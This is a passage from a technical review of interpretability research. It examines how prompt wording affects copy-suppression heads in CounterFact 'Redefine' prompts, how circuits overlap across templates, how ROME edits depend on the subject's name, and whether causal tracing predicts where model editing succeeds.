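| Many people know | Plain | 1,928 | 6,988 | 3,817 |
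| Many people know | Consider | 761 | 6,126 | 3,264 |
| Many people know | Many people know | 10 | 2,990 | 3,297 |

The first row is the original setting, where the model gives 412 factual answers with the heads at normal strength and 5,032 at α = 5. When the false sentence has the "Consider" frame and the unfinished one stays plain, the model gives 2,186 factual answers at normal strength and 7,651 at α = 5. The unfinished sentence is identical in both settings, so rewording only the sentence before it makes factual answers about five times as common at normal strength.

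With the other two frames as well, the model gives the fewest factual answers when the false sentence and the unfinished sentence share a frame. When both begin "Many people know", 10 answers in 10,000 are factual, compared with 749 when the false sentence is plain. Campregher and colleagues suggest that a change of frame gives the model a weaker cue to copy the answer from the false sentence.

When the frames differ, their order also affects the rate. "Consider" followed by plain gives 2,186 factual answers, while plain followed by "Consider" gives 603. One possible reason is that the plain ending puts the name directly before the relation, as in the prompts used to build the dataset. The other frames put "It" there, so the model has to connect the pronoun with the name. "It" also doesn't suit some subjects, such as people, for whom a prompt would read "Consider Thomas Ong. It is a citizen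 of".

At α = 5, the intervention increases the number of factual answers in all nine combinations. The increase is between 5,060 and 5,572 answers in the six combinations with different frames, a narrow range given how much their starting points differ. It is smaller in the three with identical frames, between 2,851 and 4,620. Factual answers increase by a factor of twelve in the plain prompts and only three and a half in the "Consider" and plain combination, even though that combination gains more factual answers. The original jump from 4% to 50% looks dramatic largely because the starting rate is low, and the repeated sentence helps keep it low.

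The best value of α also depends on the wording. It is 10 when the frames are identical and 5 when they differ. Campregher and colleagues think copying is stronger when the frames match, so overcoming it takes a stronger intervention. The counts include only factual answers, so they do not show whether the prompts that stopped producing the factual answer between α = 5 and α = 10 went back to the false answer or produced some other word.

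All nine combinations use "was developed by" in both sentences, so induction heads could still copy "Google". The count of 2,186 factual answers therefore doesn't measure how often the model would answer factually without a pattern to copy.

### Other words in place of "Redefine"

Campregher and colleagues also replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, from single words such as "Repeat" and "Update" to whole instructions such as "Pretend the following is true". Logit inspection showed that all the important heads in GPT-2 small still supported the same answer as with "Redefine", with limited variation in the strength of their support.

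Dotsinski and colleagues tested what such a change does to the answers. They took their repaired set of 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and changed nothing but the opening word. Their reasoning was that a model which simply finishes a repeated sentence should not be affected by a word in front of it. The percentages here are shares of all 6,098 prompts:

| Opening | Factual answers at normal strength | Factual answers at α = 5 |
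|---|---|---|
| Assess | 388 (6.4%) | 2,843 (46.6%) |
| Validate | 380 (6.2%) | 2,888 (47.4%) |
| Redefine | 304 (5.0%) | 2,722 (44.6%) |
| Verify | 259 (4.2%) | 2,487 (40.8%) |
| Fact Check | 206 (3.4%) | 1,883 (30.9%) |
| Review | 116 (1.9%) | 1,824 (29.9%) |

The paper reports a range of 30.8% to 50.2% after the intervention because it calculates the percentages only over prompts that received one of the two candidate answers. Excluding other answers makes only a small difference for these prompts.

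At normal strength, the false answer wins well over 90% of the time with every opening, which fits the idea that the model mostly repeats. The opening still matters, since the factual rate for "Assess" is more than three times that for "Review". Dotsinski and colleagues propose that "Assess" and "Validate" imply doubt about the next sentence, while "Review" and "Fact Check" often head articles that have already reached a conclusion. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the result for "Verify" is evidence against it, because "Verify" means nearly the same as "Validate" but produces fewer factual answers than "Redefine".

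They also conclude that the intervention amplifies the effect of the opening word, because the gap between the best and worst words grows from about 4 percentage points to more than 17. Measured by odds, however, the effect shrinks. With "Validate", the odds of a factual answer over a false one are about 3.5 times as high as with "Review" at normal strength, and about 2.3 times as high after amplification. The percentage-point gap still grows because amplification brings many more prompts close to the point where the answer flips, so the same or even a smaller effect of wording changes more answers. A reported success rate for these two heads can therefore vary by 17 points because of a single word that has no bearing on the facts.

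### A question in place of the repeated sentence

Dotsinski and colleagues made a more thorough change by dropping the repeated sentence. They kept the false statement and followed it with a question, so the iPhone prompt ends "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They generated the questions with a version of Google's T5 language model that another developer had trained for that task.

Without intervention, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer to 2,158 of the 4,329 prompts in this format (49.8%), compared with 5% in the repeated-sentence format. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question raised the factual rate to about the same level as amplifying two attention heads did in the original experiment.

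But the two sets do not contain the same facts. Dotsinski and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly without the false statement and gave one of the two candidate answers with it. Since this left too few prompts, they added others from counterfact-tracing, the reduced version of CounterFact. The facts that GPT-2 small can supply in answer to a question may be ones it recalls more reliably, and that alone would raise the factual rate. The share of hinted prompts may also differ. Comparing only the facts that occur in both sets would show how much of the difference between 5% and 49.8% comes from the wording.

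The question removes the repeated relation words, moves the subject to the end, and adds the cue "Answer:", so its effect does not measure repetition alone. The results for different sentence frames still suggest that repetition is a large part of it.

Amplifying L10H7 and L11H10 at α = 5 then produced the most striking percentage in the paper, 94.02% factual answers. The counts behind it are less impressive:

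| Answer to the question | Normal strength | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| Counterfactual | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

The 94% figure is the 2,751 factual answers divided by the 2,926 prompts that still received one of the two candidate answers. About 64% of all 4,329 prompts received the factual answer. The zero in the first column is there because the filter had removed every prompt with a third answer. Dotsinski and colleagues mark the percentage with an asterisk and point out the drop in the total.

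The model gave the false answer on 1,996 fewer prompts, but the factual answer on only 593 more. The other 1,403 prompts went to words that were neither. If the heads had helped the model recall the fact, most of the 1,996 should have gone to the factual answer. Dotsinski and colleagues take this as further evidence that the heads suppress copying.

Replacing the repeated sentence with a question changed the models' internal processing less than it changed their answers. Logit inspection showed the same general pattern of competition for both formats in GPT-2 small, Pythia-6.9B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B. With questions, the logit of the counterfactual token fell in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, especially in the earlier layers. The two candidate answers ended with almost equal logits in GPT-2 small, while in Pythia-6.9B the factual token had the higher logit on average, reversing the original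 result. A map of the layers and heads would look much the same for both formats, so a researcher who saw only the map would not expect one format to produce ten times as many factual answers as the other.

### When the first sentence is true

The repeated word in a Redefine prompt is always false, so these prompts cannot show whether a head suppresses any repeated word or only false ones. Campregher and colleagues separated the two possibilities by putting the true answer in the first sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by".

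The two explanations predict different results. If L10H7 and L11H10 suppress only words that the model represents as false, amplifying these heads should make little difference here, since "Apple" is correct. If they suppress copying in general, amplifying them should make "Apple" less likely and produce more errors.

The share of correct answers did fall steadily as the amplification factor α increased. For GPT-2 small, it was below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. For Pythia-6.9B, with its own three heads amplified, it was also below 70% at α = 10. Pythia's wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

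These errors are informative because the model could produce "Apple" either by copying it from the first sentence or by recalling it, and the prompt names no other company. The model still gives a different answer, as we would expect if the heads lower the logit of whichever token they attend to, regardless of whether copying or recall had raised it. The same setting, α = 5, makes GPT-2 small more accurate when the prompt contains a false statement and less accurate when it contains a true one. The heads are called "factual" because of the prompts on which researchers measured them, but they don't track whether a statement is true.

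A strong intervention might also cause errors just by disturbing the model. Campregher and colleagues checked this on the ordinary prompts by amplifying randomly chosen heads from the same layers, using four random draws. The model mostly kept giving the false answer up to α = 10 and started to produce unrelated words only above that. The effect of L10H7 and L11H10 at moderate strength is therefore specific to those heads. The control covers only GPT-2 small and prompts with a false statement, so general disturbance could still partly explain the errors in Pythia or with true statements.

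General copy suppression also explains results that a falsehood detector would not. Both heads suppress the correct name in the story about John and Mary, where no statement is false, and amplifying them on questions increases third answers more than factual ones. The heads could still be partly sensitive to meaning. The fall to just under 90% at α = 5 is moderate, and a head could suppress true and false words to different degrees. A direct test would compare the head's contribution to the logit of "Apple" in the true version with its contribution to the logit of "Google" in the false version.

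### One fact traced through several sentences

Researchers have done less to reword the prompts for causal tracing, and what they have done is mostly on a small scale. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, present a graphical tool for exploring knowledge editing, and use it to trace single facts in GPT-2 XL through different sentences. They selected only wordings that the model completes correctly:

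| Prompt | Layer with the peak |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

All six peaks lie between layers 12 and 20 of 48, so the broad region is stable, but the exact layer varies, and ROME requires an exact layer. Benz and colleagues conclude that causal tracing may be unsuitable for locating a fact at the level of a single layer, though they add that they have too few examples to settle the matter.

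Two of the Eiffel Tower prompts are stronger evidence than Benz and colleagues claim. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" are identical through the word "Tower", so the model's states are too. Yet the peak moves from layer 16 to layer 20. The difference has to come from how the model uses the restored state when it processes the later words, or from the random noise. Benz and colleagues do not report repeated traces of one unchanged prompt, which would show how far noise alone moves the peak. If the curve is as flat near its top as Zhang and Nanda's work suggests, a small disturbance would be enough to move the peak by a few layers.

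Wording also affected the results of logit inspection in these examples. In the first two Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens in layers 2 and 3, long before the traced peak. This early appearance vanished when Benz and colleagues moved "downtown" to the beginning of the sentence, so they attribute it to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle". The right answer can therefore appear early because of a neighbouring word in the template.

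*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated causal tracing with the settings Meng and colleagues recommend and also found a general pattern, but one less stable than they had reported. Many individual factual prompts did not show the division into an early and a late site.

The kind of question can matter more than the sentence frame. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) traced four types of prompt that ask a model for the current year, in both question and continuation formats. No layer or token position stood out consistently across these prompts, whereas the paper's associative task did have a stable pattern. Models may not store the current year the way they store a landmark's location, so this result limits how far tracing generalizes to other kinds of knowledge but does not contradict the findings on landmarks.

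The rough timing of recall is more robust, since it largely stayed the same when word order changed in the experiments of Geva and colleagues and in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*. For single units in the MLP blocks, though, stability across wordings seems to depend on the fact. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) examined "knowledge neurons", units that earlier work had treated as storing particular facts. It could not find a fixed set of these units for some facts, which it calls inconsistent knowledge. The paper proposes that the units correspond to the query instead of the fact, with attention helping to select them, so rewording a question would be enough to change where a search finds the answer.

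### How much circuits overlap between templates

Larger studies of wording come from circuit discovery. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when researchers replace everything else with activity from a different prompt. Most of these studies use tasks other than factual recall, so they bear on CounterFact only by analogy, but they do quantify how much the circuits for different wordings overlap.

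The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that occur in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 50, the index is 50 / 150, or 0.33. An index of 0.5 means that circuits of equal size share two thirds of their connections.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used several templates to test whether a model matches a verb to a singular or plural subject, and found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They also found distinct circuits for different templates in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, including the John and Mary task.

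Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the number of possible templates is unlimited. On one prompt they found a circuit that encouraged plural verbs, but it encouraged singular verbs when they applied it to another. If recall in CounterFact behaves the same way, an average over a few templates per relation would describe only those templates, and adding more subjects would not make it more general.

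However, low overlap between circuits is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models continue a sequence by copying from an earlier occurrence, as a model can do with a Redefine prompt, and varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Rare and common words gave visibly different circuits, but each circuit also worked on the other words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

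Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. Several routes through the network can perform the same function, and a search that removes connections one at a time has to keep one of them. Small differences in the input determine which one. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words gave different circuits with the same function. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found separate mechanisms in those models. They varied word frequency, not sentence structure, so their result does not refute Wu and colleagues. But it does mean that a comparison of templates needs to test whether each circuit works on the other template, as well as count shared connections.

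Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this kind of test. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter while keeping the task the same. They then applied the circuit found on one variant to another, and counted a failure only if the loss was larger than random variation would explain. The 136 pairs come from three models:

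| Outcome | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Transfer rarely failed completely, but it fully succeeded in less than a third of the pairs. The overlap in connections is practically the same whether a pair transfers in both directions or only one, so it would not have predicted the outcome. The losses could be large. In a task where the model has to report what a named box contains, a circuit for the first object in the list recovered 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's performance on that object, but only 27% on the eighth.

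The most stable task was sequence completion, in which the model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. All nine pairs transferred in both directions. Ortu and colleagues attribute the false answers in Redefine prompts to this behaviour, and it may partly explain why the copying heads in GPT-2 small keep their role when the opening word changes.

Rai and colleagues also found that a single circuit from a mixed dataset can contain two separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for arithmetic and for the task about boxes did not work on each other's prompts. Yet when the two tasks were combined, a single circuit found on the mixture recovered 92% of the performance on arithmetic and 70% on boxes. A circuit's high score on a collection of templates therefore does not prove that the model handles them all in the same way.

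Some rewordings leave a circuit nearly intact. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied prompts that ask a model to rate or classify text. In one case, rewording the instruction left 74.9% of the connections in common. Circuits from two halves of the same dataset shared only 65% to 70%, so the new wording changed the circuit no more than new data would have. Renaming the labels of the input fields lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. In the worst case, the circuit resembled the original no more than a circuit for a different task did. The labels, which look like a minor detail to a reader, occupy fixed places in the prompt, as the relation words do in a CounterFact template.

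*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can use the same component for two templates even though the component performs its role differently in each. A list of important heads would miss this difference. But when the paper compared two versions of the John and Mary task with the names in a different order, head L5H9 in GPT-2 small responded to almost exactly the same signals in both.

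*Query Circuits* (2025) derived circuits for the same task from one prompt and five paraphrases, and found a group of components that appeared in all six circuits and in the circuit for the whole task. Elsewhere, it reports an average Jaccard index of only around 0.3 between circuits for single prompts and the whole-task circuit. A shared core with many connections that vary from prompt to prompt would reconcile much of this literature. It would also explain why the highest-scoring heads are often the same across wordings while the total effect of changing them differs.

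### How ROME edits depend on the name

The paraphrase prompts in CounterFact reword the relation but always keep the subject's name. The paraphrase score after a ROME edit, such as the 96.4% for GPT-2 XL, therefore does not measure whether the edit works when a prompt refers to the subject in other words.

The formula for the edit makes it possible to say when a different name should trigger it. ROME adds the term Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to the matrix W, where k is the key for the edited name. Suppose another name produces the key k′ at the same block. Multiplying the new matrix by k′ gives

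Wk′ + (v_new − Wk) · [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk′] / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

The fraction at the end determines how much of the edit reaches the other name. It is 1 if the two keys are the same and 0 if they are unrelated as defined by C. It depends on how similar the keys are in that one block, and two expressions for the same thing can have very different keys.

Informal tests on GPT-2 are consistent with this. After an edit changed what "cheese" is made from, the model's answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, stayed the same. The edit did lower the probability of "milk" for other cheeses, which it should not have affected. After another edit made English the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model gave the new answer when the prompt contained her name and the old one when the prompt identified her through one of her films. These are single examples, and the results for cheese varied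 with the test prompt, but they suggest that an edit is tied to a particular wording and others the model represents similarly, rather than to the thing the words refer to.

The position of the name can decide whether an edit damages the whole model. Earlier studies had found that a single ROME edit can ruin a model's general ability to produce text if the subject is one token long and stands at the very beginning of the prompt. Benz and colleagues tried three new cases in GPT-2 XL:

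| Subject and template | Tokens in the name | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of | Several | Start | No damage |
| The capital of Germany is | One | Middle | No damage |
| China is located on the continent of | One | Start | Collapse |

For the prompt about China, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. This happened because the denominator (C⁻¹k)ᵀk was about a thousand times below its usual range. Dividing by such a small number makes the change to W so large that it affects almost everything the model writes. With a corrected version of ROME, all the measurements for China returned to normal. In the original version, the same one-token name could be safe in "The capital of China is" but severely damage the model in a template that begins with the name.

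## Whether tracing scores predict where editing works

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME from average tracing effects, which peaked close to where edits worked best on average. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing also predicts where to edit individual facts. If the largest tracing effect marks where a fact is stored, and an edit works by overwriting what is stored there, then a fact whose effect peaks in layers 1 to 3 of GPT-J should respond best to edits in different layers than a fact whose effect peaks in layers 16 to 20.

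Such differences between facts are common. ROME and its successor MEMIT can change facts in GPT-J with edits in layers 4 to 9, but the tracing effect for many facts peaks elsewhere. Some of this spread depends on the size of the tracing window. With a window of ten, the score for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the score for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below it. A wide window therefore favours layer 5 over earlier layers, and narrowing the window moves many of the peaks towards the first and last layers.

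### The facts, the edits and the two scores

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They counted a completion as correct if the true object appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens generated after the prompt. This left 652 facts, or 32.6% of the prompts in the sample.

For each fact, they used ROME to install the false object from the CounterFact record, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They repeated the edit at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 of the model's 28, for a total of 5,868 edits.

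They then compared two numbers for each edit. The first is the fractional tracing effect, the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring that layer. Tracing scores each token separately, so they used the largest score in the layer.

The second number is the rewrite score, which measures how far the edit raised the probability of the false object, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

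Rewrite score = [p_after(o_false | s, r) − p_before(o_false | s, r)] / [1 − p_before(o_false | s, r)]

If an edit raised the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.95 (invented figures), the rewrite score would be 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

### The correlation and the regression

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. Facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, the opposite of what one would expect if editing worked best where a fact is stored. The correlation is statistically significant but very weak, accounting for less than 2% of the variation. At most other layers it was close to zero, so the result doesn't support a general rule of editing away from the tracing peak.

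Hase and colleagues also used linear regression to predict each edit's rewrite score. They measured the quality of the predictions with R², the share of the variation in the scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average score every time, and an R² of 1 means every prediction is exact.

| Information used for the prediction | R² |
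|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
| Edit layer and tracing effect | 0.948 |

When the regression uses only the edit layer, it predicts the same score for every edit at layer 6, which is the average score of those edits. Adding the tracing effect lets the prediction rise or fall with the effect, at a different rate for each layer. For example, if two facts have tracing effects of 0.8 and 0.1 at layer 6, the combined regression can predict a higher score for the first. This improves R² only if facts with large effects respond differently to edits at that layer. Adding the tracing effect raised R² by only 0.001, so there was almost no difference.

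The prediction errors support the same conclusion. Predictions based on the edit layer were off by 0.02 on average, and those based on the tracing effect by about 0.21.

### How much there was to predict

These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME succeeded at almost every layer tested. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, no measure can tell us much about which edits work better.

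The high R² for the edit layer must therefore come almost entirely from the failure of edits at layer 28. The published R² of 0.947 and root mean squared error of 0.073 imply that the variance between the layer averages is about 0.095. If edits averaged 0.98 at eight layers and 0 at layer 28, that variance would be (1/9) × (8/9) × 0.98², which is also about 0.095. The average score at layer 28 was therefore probably close to zero.

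ROME writes its new value at the last token of the subject, and only attention in a later layer can carry that value to the end of the prompt. Layer 28 is the last layer, so an edit there would fail wherever the fact is stored. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) reports a matching result for GPT-2 XL. Editing the last layer gave the best score of any layer for leaving other facts unchanged, as one would expect of an edit that changes almost nothing.

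For ROME's rewrite score, then, the finding that the choice of layer matters far more than the tracing effect mostly means that the last layer is a bad place to edit. The choice of layer left only 5.3% of the variation unexplained, and the tracing effect explained about a fiftieth of that.

Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing scores predict editing success under other measures and editing methods. The paraphrase score applies the rewrite formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is 1 if an edit leaves the false object's probability unchanged for similar subjects and 0 if it changes that probability as much as possible. The three other methods were MEMIT, which spreads the edit over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new answer but limits how far any weight can move.

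| Method and score | R² from edit layer | R² from edit layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite score | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| ROME, paraphrase score | 0.279 | 0.303 |
| ROME, neighbourhood score | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| MEMIT, rewrite score | 0.677 | 0.678 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, rewrite score | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuning of five layers, rewrite score | 0.775 | 0.777 |

The results for the three other methods are the best answer to the ceiling objection. For these methods, the edit layer leaves between 22% and 32% of the variation in rewrite scores unexplained. That left much more for the tracing effect to explain, but it added at most 0.2 percentage points.

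For ROME's paraphrase score, the layer left 72% of the variation unexplained, and the tracing effect explained 2.4 percentage points of that. Some of the rest may be impossible to predict from any measure of location, because the paraphrase prompts also contain unrelated text. A gain in R² also doesn't show that larger tracing effects go with better edits, because a negative relationship raises R² too. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the average was somewhat negatively related to the tracing effect at most layers.

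The result also held for another model and another dataset. In GPT-2 XL, with edits tested at 14 of the 48 layers, tracing effects again added very little predictive power. For GPT-J edited on ZSRE, which consists of ordinary questions instead of unfinished sentences, the edit layer alone gave an R² of 0.795 for ROME's rewrite score, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.042. Within each layer, the relationship between tracing effect and rewrite score was again close to zero.

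### Whether the tracing scores were good enough

A weak relationship could also result from poor measurement of the tracing effect. Hase and colleagues counted a fact as known even if the answer appeared many tokens after the prompt, whereas tracing measures the answer's probability immediately after it. For one later experiment, they kept only facts whose true object had a probability of at least 0.02 at that point, which reduced the sample from 652 to 489. For the other quarter, the fractional effect has a denominator below 0.02 (if noise lowers the probability at all), so a tiny change in probability can produce a large score.

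Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison at layer 6 without these fractions, using the plain tracing effect at the last subject token and measuring each edit by the probability of the false object minus that of the true one. The correlation was −0.006. The lack of a positive relationship therefore doesn't seem to be due to the division, though the division may have contributed to the negative one.

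Tracing scores from the last subject token alone also showed no positive correlation with ROME's rewrite score at any layer. Taking the maximum over all tokens could have been another problem, because ROME edits at the last subject token, while the largest effect in a late layer may be at the end of the prompt. A tracing window of ten gave nearly the same results as a window of five.

Tracing scores may predict edit success poorly because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit reaches part of them. To test this, Hase and colleagues selected 74 facts with concentrated tracing effects, where at most three layers besides the peak had an effect at least half as large as the peak. If location matters to editing, it should matter most for these facts. The edit layer alone predicted edit success with an R² of 0.927, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.929.

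They also tried another localization method. Instead of restoring clean states in a noised run, as tracing does, they set the MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in an otherwise normal run, five layers at a time, and measured how much the answer's probability fell. This measure didn't predict edit success either, so the mismatch isn't specific to methods that add noise.

### Making the edit resemble the tracing

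Besides intervening in a different place from ROME, causal tracing starts from a noised subject and measures recovery of the true answer, while ROME starts from an intact prompt and installs a false answer. Hase and colleagues designed four new editing problems to test whether these differences explain the mismatch. They call the original problem Error Injection.

| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
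|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Intact | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more probable |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more probable |

Fact Erasure and Fact Amplification test an obvious objection to the original result, which is that where a model stores a fact should matter for removing or strengthening that fact, even if it might not matter for installing a new one. Fact Forcing, which makes a model answer questions about a noised name, has little practical use. It is designed to match causal tracing as closely as possible, with the same damaged input and the same target. Hase and colleagues used all four editing methods on each problem and adapted the rewrite score to the new targets.

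The tracing effect remained a poor predictor. For Fact Erasure it added at most 0.3 percentage points to the R² from the edit layer, and for Fact Amplification at most 1.1. Tracing Reversal produced a gain of 1.5 points with ROME and less with the other methods. The largest gains came from Fact Forcing with fine-tuning:

| Method for Fact Forcing | R² from edit layer | R² from edit layer and tracing effect |
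|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.697 | 0.724 |
| Fine-tuning of five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |
| ROME | 0.422 | 0.425 |
| MEMIT | 0.345 | 0.354 |

According to Hase and colleagues, the match is closer because the subject is noised. Results were similar for different target answers, and for lowering and raising the probability of the true answer, which leaves the noise as the main difference. The noise cannot be sufficient by itself, however, because ROME and MEMIT received the same noised input and showed much smaller gains.

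The figure of about 3% understates the relationship between tracing scores and fine-tuning, because it is a share of all the variation, including variation between layers. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned five layers, the edit layer left 36.6% of the variation unexplained, and the tracing effect accounted for 3.2 points of that, or nearly 9%. That is still modest, but it shows that the tracing scores contain some information about individual facts, so measurement error alone can't explain why they predict almost nothing about Error Injection.

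Even for Fact Forcing, someone who wants the edit to succeed would do better to ignore the fact's tracing scores and always edit an early or middle layer. Several of the smaller gains in R² were also statistically significant, because with thousands of edits even a 0.1-point increase can pass a significance test, but an increase that small doesn't help in choosing a layer.

### Where a model carries information and where an edit can change it

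Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing involve different questions. Tracing identifies the internal states that carry information about the answer while the model processes a prompt. Choosing an edit requires knowing which weights to change so that the model gives a different answer. Restoring an MLP block's output also restores what earlier layers contributed to it, whereas an edit changes only the block's weights.

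They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, even layers where the fact's tracing effect is largest. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The way ROME works makes this plausible. The new value it writes only has to influence later layers more strongly than the remaining information about Spain does, without necessarily replacing a stored copy of "Spain". This would be possible over a wide range of layers if the model has a distinctive key for the subject and enough layers remain to carry the new value to the end of the prompt. The high rewrite scores from layer 1 to layer 25 and the failure at layer 28 fit this account, but Hase and colleagues didn't test it directly.

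They also point out that it is surprising that ROME can insert a new fact at so many different layers. Earlier work found that swapping the layers of a Transformer, the type of network behind all these models, greatly damages its performance, so later layers depend on receiving the right kind of information at the right stage. One possible explanation is that ROME finds a separate value for each layer, and so can adapt the new information to that layer. Comparing the values it finds for the same fact at different layers would help to test this.

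A state can carry information that the model needs even if editing the weights in that layer has no special advantage, so causal tracing is still a valid method for studying how models process facts. But this removes the main reason for using a fact's tracing peak to choose which layer to edit. It also weakens the reverse argument, that a successful edit at the identified location confirms the fact is stored there. If the same edit works at both layer 6 and layer 17, its success at layer 6 is not evidence that the fact was stored in that layer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) also questions this kind of confirmation.

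Tracing has been more useful for choosing a token than for choosing a layer. It drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence, because the average could reflect other factors. The averages disagree in at least one model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that in DiffuGPT-m, a small masked diffusion model, the tracing effect was largest at the first subject token, but edits succeeded in 91% of cases at the last subject token and only 62% at the first.

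### Choosing one layer for a whole dataset

Even if tracing cannot find the best layer for editing each fact, its scores averaged across facts might still identify a good layer for all of them. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence on this.

Datta and colleagues first measured how much one could gain by choosing a layer for each fact separately. They edited facts at every layer of three models with R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, and recorded the best result for each fact. They then compared the average of these best results with the average from the best single layer. On CounterFact, the rewrite accuracy was as follows:

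| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 98.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 100% | 99.95% |
| Gemma3-12B | 100% | 100% |

A perfect method for choosing a layer for each fact could therefore improve this measure by at most 1.3 points. This is the ceiling problem again, so the location of an individual fact hardly matters if the aim is only to make the model give the new answer to the main CounterFact prompt.

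Harder edits leave more room to improve accuracy by choosing a layer for each edit. On WikiBio, where the new text is a longer statement about a person, GPT-2 XL reached 89.0% accuracy with the best layer for each edit and 82.6% with the best single layer. Gemma3-12B reached 93.0% and 85.4%. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the best layer for each edit was picked from dozens of results after the fact. WikiBio would still be a better dataset than CounterFact for testing whether tracing can predict the best layer for an individual edit.

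Datta and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing a single layer. They found one layer by averaging tracing effects over a small sample, and another with their own method, which uses gradients for the old and the new answer. For comparison, they also averaged the results from three randomly chosen layers. The table gives the rewrite accuracy on ZSRE:

| Model | Random layers | Layer from tracing | Layer from gradients | Best single layer |
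|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4% | 96.7% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.8% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% | 97.6% |

Choosing the layer to edit by average tracing effect worked better than choosing at random in all three models, but the advantage was negligible in LLaMA2-7B. The random baseline is also weak because it averages only three layers, so one unsuitable layer can pull it down. In Gemma3-12B, the layer chosen by tracing performed much worse than the best layer, and it scored 70.4% on reworded questions, compared with 76.9% for the random layers.

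These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Averaged tracing effects can point to a generally useful part of a model even if differences in those effects between facts don't predict which edits will succeed. The further supporting study that Datta and colleagues cite is Hase's own doctoral thesis, so it isn't an independent replication of the original finding.

The best layer to edit also depends on the goal of the edit. For GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, Datta and colleagues got the highest accuracy on the main prompt by editing layer 18, but the best results on questions that require reasoning from the new fact by editing layer 15. Hase and colleagues found a stronger conflict in GPT-J. They had the unedited model write short texts that began with the subject's name and "is a", then checked whether an edit made those texts less probable. Editing late layers generally preserved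 this other knowledge about the subject better than editing early ones, whereas the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were mostly better for early layers. A tracing map has one peak for each fact, so it can't show which of these goals editing a given layer would serve.

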